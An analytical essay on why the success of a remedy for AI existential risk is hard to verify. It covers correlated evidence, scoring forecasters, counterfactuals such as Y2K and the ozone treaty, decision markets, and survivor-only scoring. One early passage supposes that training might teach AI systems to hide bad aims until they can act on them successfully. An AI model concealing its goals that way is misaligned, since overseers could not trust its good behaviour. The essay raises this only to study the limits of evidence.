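An old record can still provide some evidence after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. Their assessor starts 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios in either season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They calculate the lowest confidence she could reasonably have that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios it is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises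 it to about 89.9%, roughly as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would, and further winter driving raises it almost no further.

That saving is useful, but it depends on the car staying the same and on good reasons to think that the new conditions are no worse. AI systems do change, and people disagree about whether the next ones will be more dangerous. An optimist who assumes they won't be is already assuming most of what she wants to show.

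A subtler problem is that test results may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which the result of one test can affect the next. If each test is certain to have the same result as the one before, a program with failure probability x passes n tests in a row with probability 1 − x, however large n is, so a thousand passes are no more informative than one.

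The same could easily be true of a remedy for AI risk. Suppose a training method either gives AI systems good aims or teaches them to hide bad aims until they can act on them successfully. Fifty years without a catastrophe would not be fifty separate tests of the method, because the systems would behave well throughout in either case.

Salako and Zhao also found that a long clean record can eventually make a cautious assessor less confident. Their assessor allows a 5% chance that successes come in clusters, and they calculate the lowest confidence her stated beliefs permit. As the successes accumulate, this figure rises at first and then falls towards zero. It falls because even a good program with a small, steady failure rate should eventually fail, so a very long unbroken run of passes starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that nobody is noticing the failures.

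There is an important exception. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a program might have no faults at all, which would explain an endless run of passes. A faultless program is the closest parallel to a risk that has ended. But an observer must give that possibility a reasonable chance to begin with. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that D has ended the risk completely and a 70% chance that it has left a steady risk of 1% a year. After fifty safe years, she should put the chance that D ended the risk at 41%. Reaching 90% takes about 300 safe years, even if the years are independent.

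### How airliners get off the ground

According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), airliners can enter service partly because nobody asks for proof about their whole future at once. Test flights before certification might number about a thousand, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by the time the paper appeared. A thousand flights cannot support a claim about 62 million, but together with prior confidence in how carefully the engineers wrote and checked the software, they may support a claim about the first six months, when only a few of the aircraft are in service. If those months go well, they add evidence for a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues turned this "confidence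 bootstrapping" into a formal method for self-driving cars.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why claims about short periods are much easier to support. After fifty safe years, even their ignorant observer would give a 99% chance that the next six months will be safe too.

Something like this could work for AI if progress is as gradual as in option I of Yudkowsky's market. But humanity would have to be able to survive early failures, as it survives the loss of an aircraft, and each stage would have to resemble the next. Even then, the method would support claims only about the next stage. A government might be wise to renew its confidence every six months, yet never be justified in saying that the risk was over.

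### Can anyone catch an exaggerator?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that many outcomes of other kinds would show more about a forecaster than this one outcome does. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can overestimate rare risks by a factor of thousands without anyone being able to tell from her scores.

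Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. The events to be forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters are generously assumed to know every one of them. F reports these probabilities exactly. G does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she says 1% for an event with a chance of one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor say that for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

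They worked out only how the numbers grow as G's minimum shrinks and left out the constants. The recalculation below is not theirs. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below ε, and usually not by much. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage is about

- ε²/4, or 0.000025, with the logarithmic score
- ε³/3, or 0.00000033, with the Brier score

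Luck affects the scores far more than this. The variance of F's score on a single event is 1/4 with the logarithmic rule and 7/180 with the Brier rule, and G's is almost the same. If F and G forecast different events, the number of forecasts that each must make is

N = 2 × variance × 1.645² / advantage²

where 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and corresponds to a 95% chance. This gives the first row of the table.

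| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events | 2.1 billion each | 1.9 trillion each |
| The same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same events, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The published figures are therefore somewhat too low for the case that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But that case is an odd choice, because the two forecasters predict different events, and one may get easier events than the other. When F and G forecast the same events, as competing weather forecasters do, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and the luck on those events cancels out. The number of events needed then drops by a factor of about 20,000 with the logarithmic score and about 20 million with the Brier score. If they skip the events on which they agree, the number drops by another factor of 100.

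The last two rows are slightly optimistic, because they rely on the normal distribution, which is only a rough guide when just five or six of the 1,100 rare events would happen. A more careful calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 1,400. A simple count also shows why a number of this size is enough. G says 1% each time, which implies that about 14 of 1,400 events will happen, but about 7 do.

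Bigger exaggerations are easier to catch. If the true probabilities are all around one in a million and G keeps saying 1%, about 300 events are enough, since at 1% each there would be less than a 5% chance that none of them happened. Narayanan and Kapoor call overestimates of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong, because an insurer with a few thousand policies can detect them.

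But forecasters of AI risk don't have a thousand comparable events. Such events would have to be rare and resolve while the forecasters were still around to learn from them. They would also have to be independent, because if one caused another, a thousand events might amount to one or two. And a forecaster would have to judge them with the same reasoning she applies to AI catastrophes, or her mistakes about one would reveal nothing about the other. Years supply only one event every twelve months and, as we have seen, are not alike. Extinction risks from other sources are few, and none has happened. A thousand questions about unlikely elections, bankruptcies and storms could be written, and the results might well show that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks in general, but people could still dispute whether she exaggerates the risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore still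 holds for AI risk, but the reason is the shortage of comparable events rather than the hundred million forecasts.

They also suspect that scoring rules push forecasters towards high numbers. The logarithmic rule's penalty for misplaced certainty is infinite, so they think an unsure forecaster will sensibly choose the upper end of her range. A footnote adds, more exactly, that a proper rule rewards her for reporting the mean of her range. If she thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be the right figure, she should say 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. This is ordinary averaging, and anyone deciding how much to spend on precautions would want her to do it. But a forecast of 0.5% can therefore come from someone who thinks there is an even chance that the danger is practically nil.

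### Is an unscorable number useless?

Narayanan and Kapoor give three grounds for thinking that nobody can measure skill at forecasting existential risk. The thought experiment belongs to the second.

The first is the lack of a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, such as an insurer's records of house fires. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but they can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have seen. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters are hard to judge for the same reason. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year,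 we would not start preparing for them.

Their second reason is that catastrophes of this kind are rare, so even a long record contains few or none. Their third is that a forecast for 2100 can't help anyone choose between forecasters today. They accept that scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts might get around this third problem, though not the other two.

Some people who distrust the existing forecasts do not accept all three grounds. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, looked for a reliable combined forecast of existential risk and found none. But he denies that extinction from misaligned AI is a low-probability event, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%, a figure he describes as poorly thought out. If he is roughly right, G's habit of never going below 1% is irrelevant. It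 would still be hard to show that he was right. Survival until 2100 would favour a forecast of 1% over his by only two to one.

Defenders of forecasting mostly dispute a different step, the one from "nobody can score this" to "policymakers should ignore it". They argue that people will make claims about AI risk anyway, and that words such as "negligible" and "unlikely" mean very different things to different readers. With numbers, two people can at least see how far apart they are, and can work out what would change their minds. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1 in 50,000 and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. The sceptic gives a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national power grid within two years, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of the risk to 1 in 1,000. The colleague gives the attack an 80% chance, and it would barely change his estimate.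 The question about the attack will resolve, and an attack would favour the colleague's forecast of it by 80 to 1, far more than survival could favour either person's forecast on the main question.

This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but it does not make the 10% or the 1 in 50,000 any more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor concede a fair amount of this. They don't object to forecasting existential risk as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts of nearer and better-defined AI milestones can be useful to governments. They object to justifying costly restrictions with numbers that nobody can justify. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. Someone who would put that burden on whoever is creating the danger could accept everything they say about scoring and still want the restrictions.

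The essay partly shares this problem. Near the end, it says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. With the restriction as D, this means that P(X | D) is higher than P(X | not D). The essay gives no figure for either probability, and whichever policy governments choose, at most one of the two will ever have an outcome to check it against.

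## Whether the development made the difference

Anyone deciding whether to bring about D is comparing two futures that are identical up to the point where D happens in one but not the other. The difference in risk between them is the counterfactual effect of D. If a treaty would lower the risk from 20% to 5%, its counterfactual effect is a cut of 15 percentage points. Only one of the futures will take place, so nobody will observe the difference.

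Forecasting questions usually ask for the conditional probabilities P(X | D) and P(X | not D) instead. These compare futures where D happens with futures where it doesn't, and those futures may differ in many other ways. People in hospital today are much more likely to die this week than people who aren't, but sending a patient home would not make her safer. To distinguish causing D from observing it, statisticians write P(X | do(D)) for the risk of X if somebody brings D about and everything before it stays the same.

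The problem arises even when this distinction doesn't matter. Suppose for now that D depends only on chance, so that worlds with and without it are otherwise alike.

### A believer, a sceptic and a pessimist

Three forecasters disagree about D:

- A thinks D cuts the risk from 20% to 0.1%
- B thinks the risk is 0.1% with or without D
- C thinks the risk is 20% with or without D

A thinks D works. B and C both think it does nothing, B because there was hardly any danger and C because D doesn't reduce it. The table covers the four ways things can turn out and gives the probability each forecaster assigned to the outcome, given whether D happened.

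| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, no catastrophe | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| D, catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| No D, no catastrophe | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| No D, catastrophe | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

If D happens and humanity survives, A and B get identical scores and C does slightly worse. Someone who initially thought the three equally likely to be right should now give A and B 35.7% each and C 28.6%. Her probability that D made any difference has risen from 33.3% to 35.7%.

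A longer record would not break the tie between A and B, because they give the same probabilities for worlds with D. If we could replay history a thousand times with D, we would soon know whether C was right, but A and B would still be level. They differ only about worlds without D, where survival favours B by 1.25 to 1 and a catastrophe favours A by 200 to 1. But A and C give the same probabilities for those worlds, so to support A against both rivals we would need at least one world with D and another without.

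It would be easy to tell whether D made the difference if we could observe enough worlds. If fourteen worlds went without D and all of them survived, that would favour B over A by more than 20 to 1. Medical researchers do the same with patients when they give a drug to some and withhold it from others.

The tie matters in practice. Suppose D is an expensive treaty that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and after fifty quiet years a government proposes to let it lapse. A says that this would bring back most of the original danger, and B says that it would save a great deal of money at almost no risk. Both have excellent records, but those records can't help the government decide which of them to believe.

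If D never happens, a forecast conditional on D is void. Betting sites return the traders' money, and forecasting sites give nobody a score. The companion forecast, of the risk without D, is void if D does happen. So one of the two forecasts needed to estimate D's effect always goes unscored. People who propose unlikely remedies are especially safe from correction. If D has a 2% chance of happening, a forecast of how well it would work has a 98% chance of never being scored.

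### The quiet New Year of 2000

The same difficulty arose with the Y2K bug, where the outcome is known. For decades, programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of the year, so many programs would have treated 2000 as 1900. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported that experts expected 1% to 3% of embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) to fail. Such devices contained perhaps 25 billion chips, and 1% of those would be 250 million. Some programs that dealt with dates after 1999 were already failing.

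Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost of preparing at about $300 billion, and other estimates range from $200 billion to $600 billion. Very little happened when the date came. A man in New York got a $91,000 late fee for a rented video. American spy satellites stopped working for days, according to Mental Floss' *7 Problems Y2K Actually Caused*. Radiation equipment failed at a nuclear facility in Ishikawa, Japan, but backups kept the public safe, according to National Geographic.

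People who had predicted that civilization would break down despite the repairs were in C's position, and they were wrong. But the quiet New Year could not settle the argument over whether the repairs had prevented a disaster or there had been none to prevent.

The sceptics had better evidence than B would have, because countries had prepared to very different degrees. In early 1998, Washington Technology (1998) reported that much of Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe had barely begun preparing. National Geographic says that Italy, Russia and South Korea did little and had no more trouble than the countries that spent heavily. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, a magazine article from shortly after the event, similarly compares Italy and Paraguay, which spent little, with the United States, which spent $100 billion. The countries that prepared little seem to provide the missing comparison,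 a world without D.

Defenders of the repairs have several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* argues that developing countries, as well as Russia and Eastern Europe, depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report republished by the Cult Education Institute, adds that many countries worked hard in the last few months, with help from those that had started early. It also describes much of the information about readiness abroad as "scarce, vague or arbitrary". John Hamre, the US deputy defense secretary, thought Pentagon analysts might have gone wrong by assuming the rest of the world did business as Americans did.

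Italy is the most awkward case for the defenders, since it was rich and used plenty of computers. But it did make some effort. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported in January 1999 that Italy had just started a national programme, and quoted a cabinet undersecretary, Franco Bassanini, who apologized for starting "a little late". Italian companies could also install software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. Italy was at most a country that made few repairs itself while others made many.

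The comparison between countries is therefore reasonable evidence that some of the money was wasted. A country that waited, used other people's corrections and repaired things as they broke may have got most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. But B's counterparts need a claim about what would have happened if nobody anywhere had repaired anything, and the comparison is much weaker evidence about that. The best evidence comes from testing individual machines. An engineer could set the clock forward on an unrepaired computer and watch it fail, though she couldn't do this to a whole economy to see how the failures would combine.

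AI risk is harder to assess in both respects. A catastrophe that kills everyone would kill people in every country, so no country can serve as the comparison. And nobody can test an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

### Why few people ask this about the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict these chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the worst of the predicted damage never came. A sceptic in B's position could say that it would not have come even without the restrictions, but few atmospheric scientists would take her seriously.

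To test whether restricting CFCs made the difference, scientists can use simulations to estimate the risk without the restrictions, which the historical record can't show. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which nobody had restricted CFCs and production had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

The simulation depends on its model, which people have good reasons to trust. Chemists can measure in a laboratory how fast chlorine destroys ozone. When modellers put in the CFCs that people actually released, the model has to match the ozone that satellites observe at many heights, latitudes and seasons. If the chemistry were badly wrong, the errors would show up in thousands of real measurements before anyone relied on the model to simulate an imaginary world. Scientists also saw part of the damage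 directly when they discovered the hole over Antarctica, before governments signed the treaty.

A's figure of 20% for the world without D has no such support. A comparable model would have to predict how AI systems far more capable than today's would behave, and how people would react to them. Researchers can rerun small simulated settings with and without a safety measure, but nobody has a model of civilization that has passed thousands of checks against the real one. With such a model, A and B could settle much of their disagreement without risking lives.

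### Careful worlds and frightened worlds

So far we have assumed that D happens by chance. But governments sign treaties and companies adopt safety methods for reasons, and those reasons may also affect the risk. Statisticians call this confounding, and it can make a useless remedy look effective or an effective one look harmful.

Suppose that D does nothing, and that our world is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful world has a 5% risk and an 80% chance of adopting D. A careless world has a 35% risk and a 20% chance of adopting it. Then

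P(X | D) = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11%

P(X | not D) = 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 35% = 29%

The 18-point gap exists only because careful people favor D. If somebody forced D on a careless world, its risk would stay at 35%.

Fear can have the opposite effect. Suppose D does halve the risk, but people adopt it mostly when AI systems have started to behave alarmingly. In an alarming world, the risk is 40% without D and 20% with it, and people adopt D 90% of the time. In a calm world, the risk is 2% without D and 1% with it, and people adopt D 10% of the time. If the two kinds of world are equally likely, the conditional risks are 18.1% with D and 5.8% without it.

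| | P(X \| D) | P(X \| not D) | D appears to | D really |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people adopt D | 11% | 29% | cut the risk by more than half | does nothing |
| Frightened people adopt D | 18.1% | 5.8% | triple the risk | halves the risk |

Every forecaster in these examples could be perfectly calibrated. In the careful case, the forecasts of 11% and 29% are both correct, but it would be a mistake to treat the difference between them as a reason to pay for D.

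Medical researchers often have to work out whether a factor caused an outcome or only accompanied it. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) points out that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death a little, if at all.

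One of Dynomight's political examples is closer to AI policy. In it, traders bet on the chance of nuclear war if Donald Trump orders the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would allow for the risk of American and Russian forces shooting at each other. But they would also take the order as a sign that Trump was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things, so the price would include those risks too. Traders might similarly infer from an AI treaty that governments had become cooperative, or that they had seen something terrifying in a classified briefing.

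A statistician who could observe a thousand similar worlds could compare the careful ones that adopted D with the careful ones that didn't. Because she has only one world, she has to decide by argument how much of the gap to attribute to D. She also can't tell from the numbers alone what a forecaster believes. Someone who gives a 0.1% risk with D and 20% without it might think, like A, that D is a cure, but might equally think that D is useless and that only very competent civilizations adopt it.

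### Betting on what a choice would do

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way of using conditional forecasts to make decisions. For each option, people bet on how things will turn out if the decision-maker chooses it. The decision-maker then picks the option with the best forecast, judging by the market prices, and the bets on the other options are void. These are called decision markets, and Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy. A government considering an AI treaty could set up one market on the risk if it signs and another on the risk if it refuses.

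The voided bets create a motive to lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. Traders currently give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last expert to trade agrees about wind, but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both beliefs truthfully, the company will choose wind and void the solar market, and she will earn nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but pretends that wind is hopeless, the company will choose solar. She can then expect a profit for correcting the solar forecast, even though she has steered the company into what she believes is the worse project.

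Someone who knows a lot about what would happen without an AI treaty has the same problem. She can profit from that knowledge only if governments refuse to sign, so she has a reason to make the treaty look bad.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that when the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make honesty the best policy for every forecaster in a decision market. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extended the result to any method of choosing that gives some option no chance. A rule that strictly rewards honest forecasts exists if and only if the decision-maker always gives every option some chance of being chosen.

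Suppose the government is certain to bring about D. A and B agree about the risk with D but disagree about the risk without it, and no event will ever settle that disagreement. They therefore expect the same payment for any given report. If reporting her true belief is best for A, the same report is also best for B, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to tell the truth.

If the government leaves some chance of going without D, Chen and colleagues have a simple remedy. Let d be the probability of going without D, and let s be what a forecaster would earn for her forecast of that case under an ordinary proper rule. Pay her s/d if the case arises and nothing for it otherwise. Her expected payment is

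d × (s/d) = s

which is the same as if the market were certain to settle. She no longer gains by influencing the decision. But a small d makes the possible payments enormous. If the sponsor of a market could lose at most $1 million on an option that was certain to happen, she has to be ready to lose $1 billion on one that has a chance of 1 in 1,000.

Economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to avoid making these decisions at random. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that a lender can decide without randomness if her informants all report at once. Since none of them has seen the other reports, they are unsure enough about what the lender will do that honesty is still in their interest. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of a proxy, a quantity that stands in for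 the outcome, and using those to decide. For AI risk, the value of this method would depend on how well the proxy tracked the danger.

The simplest alternative is to ask one expert for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show in their later paper that the decision-maker can then set the payments so that the expert does best by naming the option the decision-maker would prefer, and nothing has to be chosen at random. This might work well for choosing a policy. If an expert earned more when humanity survived, A would recommend D, and B and C would have no reason to object unless D was expensive. But if D was adopted and humanity survived, the expert would be paid the same whether D had saved everyone or done nothing.

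These methods are all meant to get people to say what they believe. That is useful, but it doesn't show whose beliefs are correct. A and B can both be honest and still never agree about what would have happened without D.

### The argument over futarchy

Dynomight's 2025 essay criticizing futarchy starts from the difference between P(X | D) and P(X | do(D)). Dynomight had already made this point in 2022, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and names Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, as the earliest writer known to have stated it in full generality. The 2025 essay adds an argument that the problem remains even if the decision-maker promises to follow the prices.

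In a hypothetical market, people trade contracts on two coins, each paying $1 if its coin lands heads. The organizer will toss only the coin with the higher price and will cancel the contracts on the other. One coin is slightly bent and lands heads 60% of the time. The other is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, with a 59% chance that the side is heads. The bent coin is the better choice on present knowledge. But if a trader expects others to find out which side the trick coin lands on before the market closes, she should pay more for the trick coin. She will get a dollar if it always lands heads, and her money back if it always lands tails, because its price will collapse and its contracts will be cancelled. The contract could therefore be worth almost a dollar, although the coin has only a 59% chance of landing heads.

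Something similar could easily happen with a remedy for AI risk. Suppose developers will adopt a new training method only if the next two years of research go well. Forecasts of safety conditional on adoption will then look excellent, because they leave out the futures in which the research goes badly. A government that took these forecasts today as a measure of how well the method works would adopt it too soon.

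Bolton Bailey, another participant in the debate, tried the coin example on real traders. As expected, they bid the price of the trick coin far above that of the bent coin. Bailey revealed the trick coin's nature a day before the market closed, and by the close the prices reflected what the coins would do.

Critics of Dynomight's argument focus on the moment of decision. In a reply under the essay, the commenter So8res argues that a trader can rely on a refund only while her own purchases don't affect the choice. Suppose she believes that a coin has a 40% chance of heads, and she accidentally pushes its price from 40 cents to 51, just high enough for the organizer to toss it. She should sell rather than assume that somebody has discovered good news about the coin. On this view, the prices of options that nobody expects to win may be badly wrong, but the person who pushes an option into first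 place has to believe that it is the best. Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows she is making the final trade has a reason to be honest, but doubts that a market could work well if everybody waited until the last second.

Hanson gives the fullest reply in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. He agrees that prices in the coin examples are badly biased, but says this happens only when new information arrives after traders set the price and before somebody makes the decision. He has warned about this since 1999 and thinks decision-makers can avoid it by letting people with inside knowledge trade and announcing the decision just before they make it. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

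Hanson seems to be right about many ordinary decisions. A company's board could announce that it will decide on Friday whether to fire the chief executive, and let the directors trade until Thursday night. It would be much harder to get a government to trade on everything its intelligence agencies knew about foreign AI projects. Even if it did, and the prices of both options perfectly reflected what everyone knew, the bets on the rejected option would still be void. So8res similarly argues that when a rich trader pushes the market toward the option that benefits him, better-informed traders can't take his money on the rejected option, because those bets never settle. A company that makes hundreds of similar decisions could still learn over the years whose advice to trust, but humanity is unlikely to get that many similar decisions about D.

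### Dice and extinction

Random choice would solve both the incentive problem and the confounding problem. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson points out that randomly canceling a good change usually does less harm than randomly making a bad one. He therefore suggests that an organization run by decision markets randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. Out of a thousand such proposals, it would then have about fifty random rejections to learn from. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that randomizing restores the causal estimate only by breaking the link between the prices and the decision. That is true, but breaking it 5% of the time would be tolerable for most proposals.

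Withholding a development is usually the less harmful choice, but withholding a remedy against extinction can be the more harmful one. If A is right, withholding D raises the risk by 19.9 percentage points, so a 5% chance of withholding it adds about one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive. Reducing the chance to 1 in 1,000 still leaves 1.6 million expected deaths.

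The experiment would also be a poor one. There is a 95% chance that D would go ahead, which would leave A and B tied. If D did not go ahead, humanity would probably survive even if A was right, and that outcome would favour B by only 1.25 to 1. Strong evidence for A could come only from the catastrophe that D was meant to prevent, and if A is right, the chance of that is 5% × 20%, or 1%.

People who are fairly confident in D would therefore refuse to let dice decide whether to use it. B and C would lose nothing by agreeing, but they already think D is useless and would rather drop it if it costs anything. Chen and colleagues noticed a mild form of this problem in their own scheme. A manager who promises to occasionally hire the slower of two programmers is "simply not credible", because she will want the faster one when she hires. A government that believed A would have an overwhelming reason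 to ignore a roll that ruled out D. Forecasters would know this, so they would treat the chance of going without D as zero and would no longer be rewarded for forecasting that case honestly.

A government could instead decide at random whether to delay D by a year. If A's 20% is spread evenly over a century, a year without D would mean about 16 million expected deaths. Surviving that year would favour B over A by 1.002 to 1.

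## Scores that only survivors can keep

If D fails and everybody dies, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. This creates three problems that are easy to confuse. A forecaster who is scored only if humanity survives has a reason to understate the danger. Historians can list a failed remedy only if they survived its failure. And philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their own survival as evidence that D worked. These problems need separate treatment because paying forecasters differently might fix the incentive without recovering any lost records.

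### Paid only if the world survives

A manager wants to know how likely her company is to go bankrupt next quarter. She asks an employee and promises to pay him for accuracy once the quarter is over. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the employee should say zero whatever he thinks, because a bankrupt company won't pay him. An expert on pandemics would similarly have little interest in a reward paid after a global catastrophe.

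Let p be a forecaster's true probability of catastrophe and q the probability she reports. If someone scores her only when humanity survives, the outcome is always 0 and her Brier score is q². She expects this to happen with probability 1 − p, so her expected penalty is

(1 − p)q²

This is smallest at q = 0, whatever she believes. The logarithmic score has the same flaw, as does every other proper rule, because they all give their best score to someone who was certain and right.

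If only survivors can be scored, C, the forecaster who thinks a 20% risk remains even with D, can expect a better score by copying A's forecast of 0.1% than by giving her own. If somebody could score her in every case, she would expect a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.16 for saying 20% and 0.20 for saying 0.1%. With scores only for survivors, her expected penalty is 0.032 for saying 20% and almost nothing for saying 0.1%.

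A forecaster therefore risks nothing by praising a remedy. She can say that a treaty, a new training method or a global day of prayer would end the danger, and she will get a nearly perfect score in every world where the remedy happens and anyone is alive to check. If she adds that humanity is doomed without it, that prediction can't be scored once the remedy happens.

A low chance of getting a score would not cause this problem by itself. Lehmann notes that people still do best to be honest about whether ten scientific studies would replicate, even if researchers will repeat only one of them. The incentive fails when the chance of getting a score depends on the answer. Let w be how much a forecaster cares about her score after a catastrophe, relative to her score in a surviving world. Her expected penalty is then

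p × w(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

and her best report is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

| Weight on scores after a catastrophe (w) | Best report for someone who believes 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.25% |
| 0 | 0% |

Few forecasters would do this calculation, but concern for reputation could have the same effect. If a commentator underestimates the risk of extinction and extinction follows, no one will be left to criticize her mistake.

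### Impatient forecasters

The weight can also be greater than 1, and this affects forecasts of D itself. A question on whether governments will sign an AI treaty by 2056 can resolve YES as early as next month but NO only in 2056. Most people would rather have a reward next month than in thirty years. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that proper rules stop rewarding honesty when forecasters prefer earlier rewards and get their scores as soon as the event occurs.

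Suppose a forecaster gives the treaty a 20% chance and thinks that governments will sign it very soon or not at all. If she would want a reward to grow by 5% for each year she has to wait, a score now is worth 4.3 times as much to her as one in 2056. Her best report under the formula above is then 52%, even though she believes the chance is 20%.

To see whether real people behave like this, Hoga and Lehmann examined the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus in August 2024. They compared the calibration of 202 active forecasters on 775 questions that resolved on a fixed date and 798 about events that could happen early but could not be ruled out early. When the forecast was 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% on the others. Among events that could happen early, those that happened about 70% of the time had an average forecast of 79%. The gap remained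 when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's own results on the two kinds of question and adjusted for topic.

It is less certain that impatience explains the gap, since people might simply overestimate the chance of dramatic change. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts are too low when a question asks whether something will *not* happen, and they think a cognitive bias is unlikely to produce that pattern. But someone who overestimates the chance of a coup will also underestimate the chance of no coup, so the pattern doesn't rule out overestimation. Whatever the cause, the forecasts were too high even though half of them looked less than four months ahead, and Hoga and Lehmann expect a stronger effect over longer periods.

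A badly designed score can produce the same distortion even in patient people. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, studied the version of the Brier score then in use on Good Judgment Open and similar sites, which averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the time the question was open. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves NO after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't, so w is 26. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by saying 74% for the first two weeks.

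Sempere and Lawsen also consider an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. They say the best report is 99.86%, apparently because they put 1 into their formula instead of 0.01. The correct figure is 88%, which is still far above the event's 1% chance.

At least one forecaster in the top 1% on the forecasting site Foretell had noticed that forecasters benefit more from answers that come early. He wrote in a comment on a question about antitrust lawsuits that a YES would earn him a lot of points, while a NO would probably take five years, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

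Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies:

- paying more for later answers, which requires knowing how impatient each forecaster is
- giving everyone their scores on a fixed date, however early the answer arrives
- offering no rewards, which also removes the reason to be careful
- correcting the forecasts afterwards, which requires knowing how people distort them

They prefer the fixed date, which would probably work for a treaty that might be signed by 2028. But if a question closes in 2056, nobody would get a score for thirty years, and many forecasters would stop caring.

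Both distortions help someone who wants to promote a remedy. If the forecaster who gives the treaty a 20% chance also believed, like C, that it would leave a 20% risk, these incentives would lead her to report that the treaty has a 52% chance of happening and would remove the risk entirely.

### A history without failures

Imagine 1,024 civilizations that each face ten deadly dangers, one after another. For each danger, they find a remedy that has a 50% chance of working. On average, one civilization survives all ten. Its historians can list ten remedies and ten successes, and a politician there might argue that the eleventh will surely work too. If the remedies worked 99.9% of the time, the historians of almost every civilization would write the same list.

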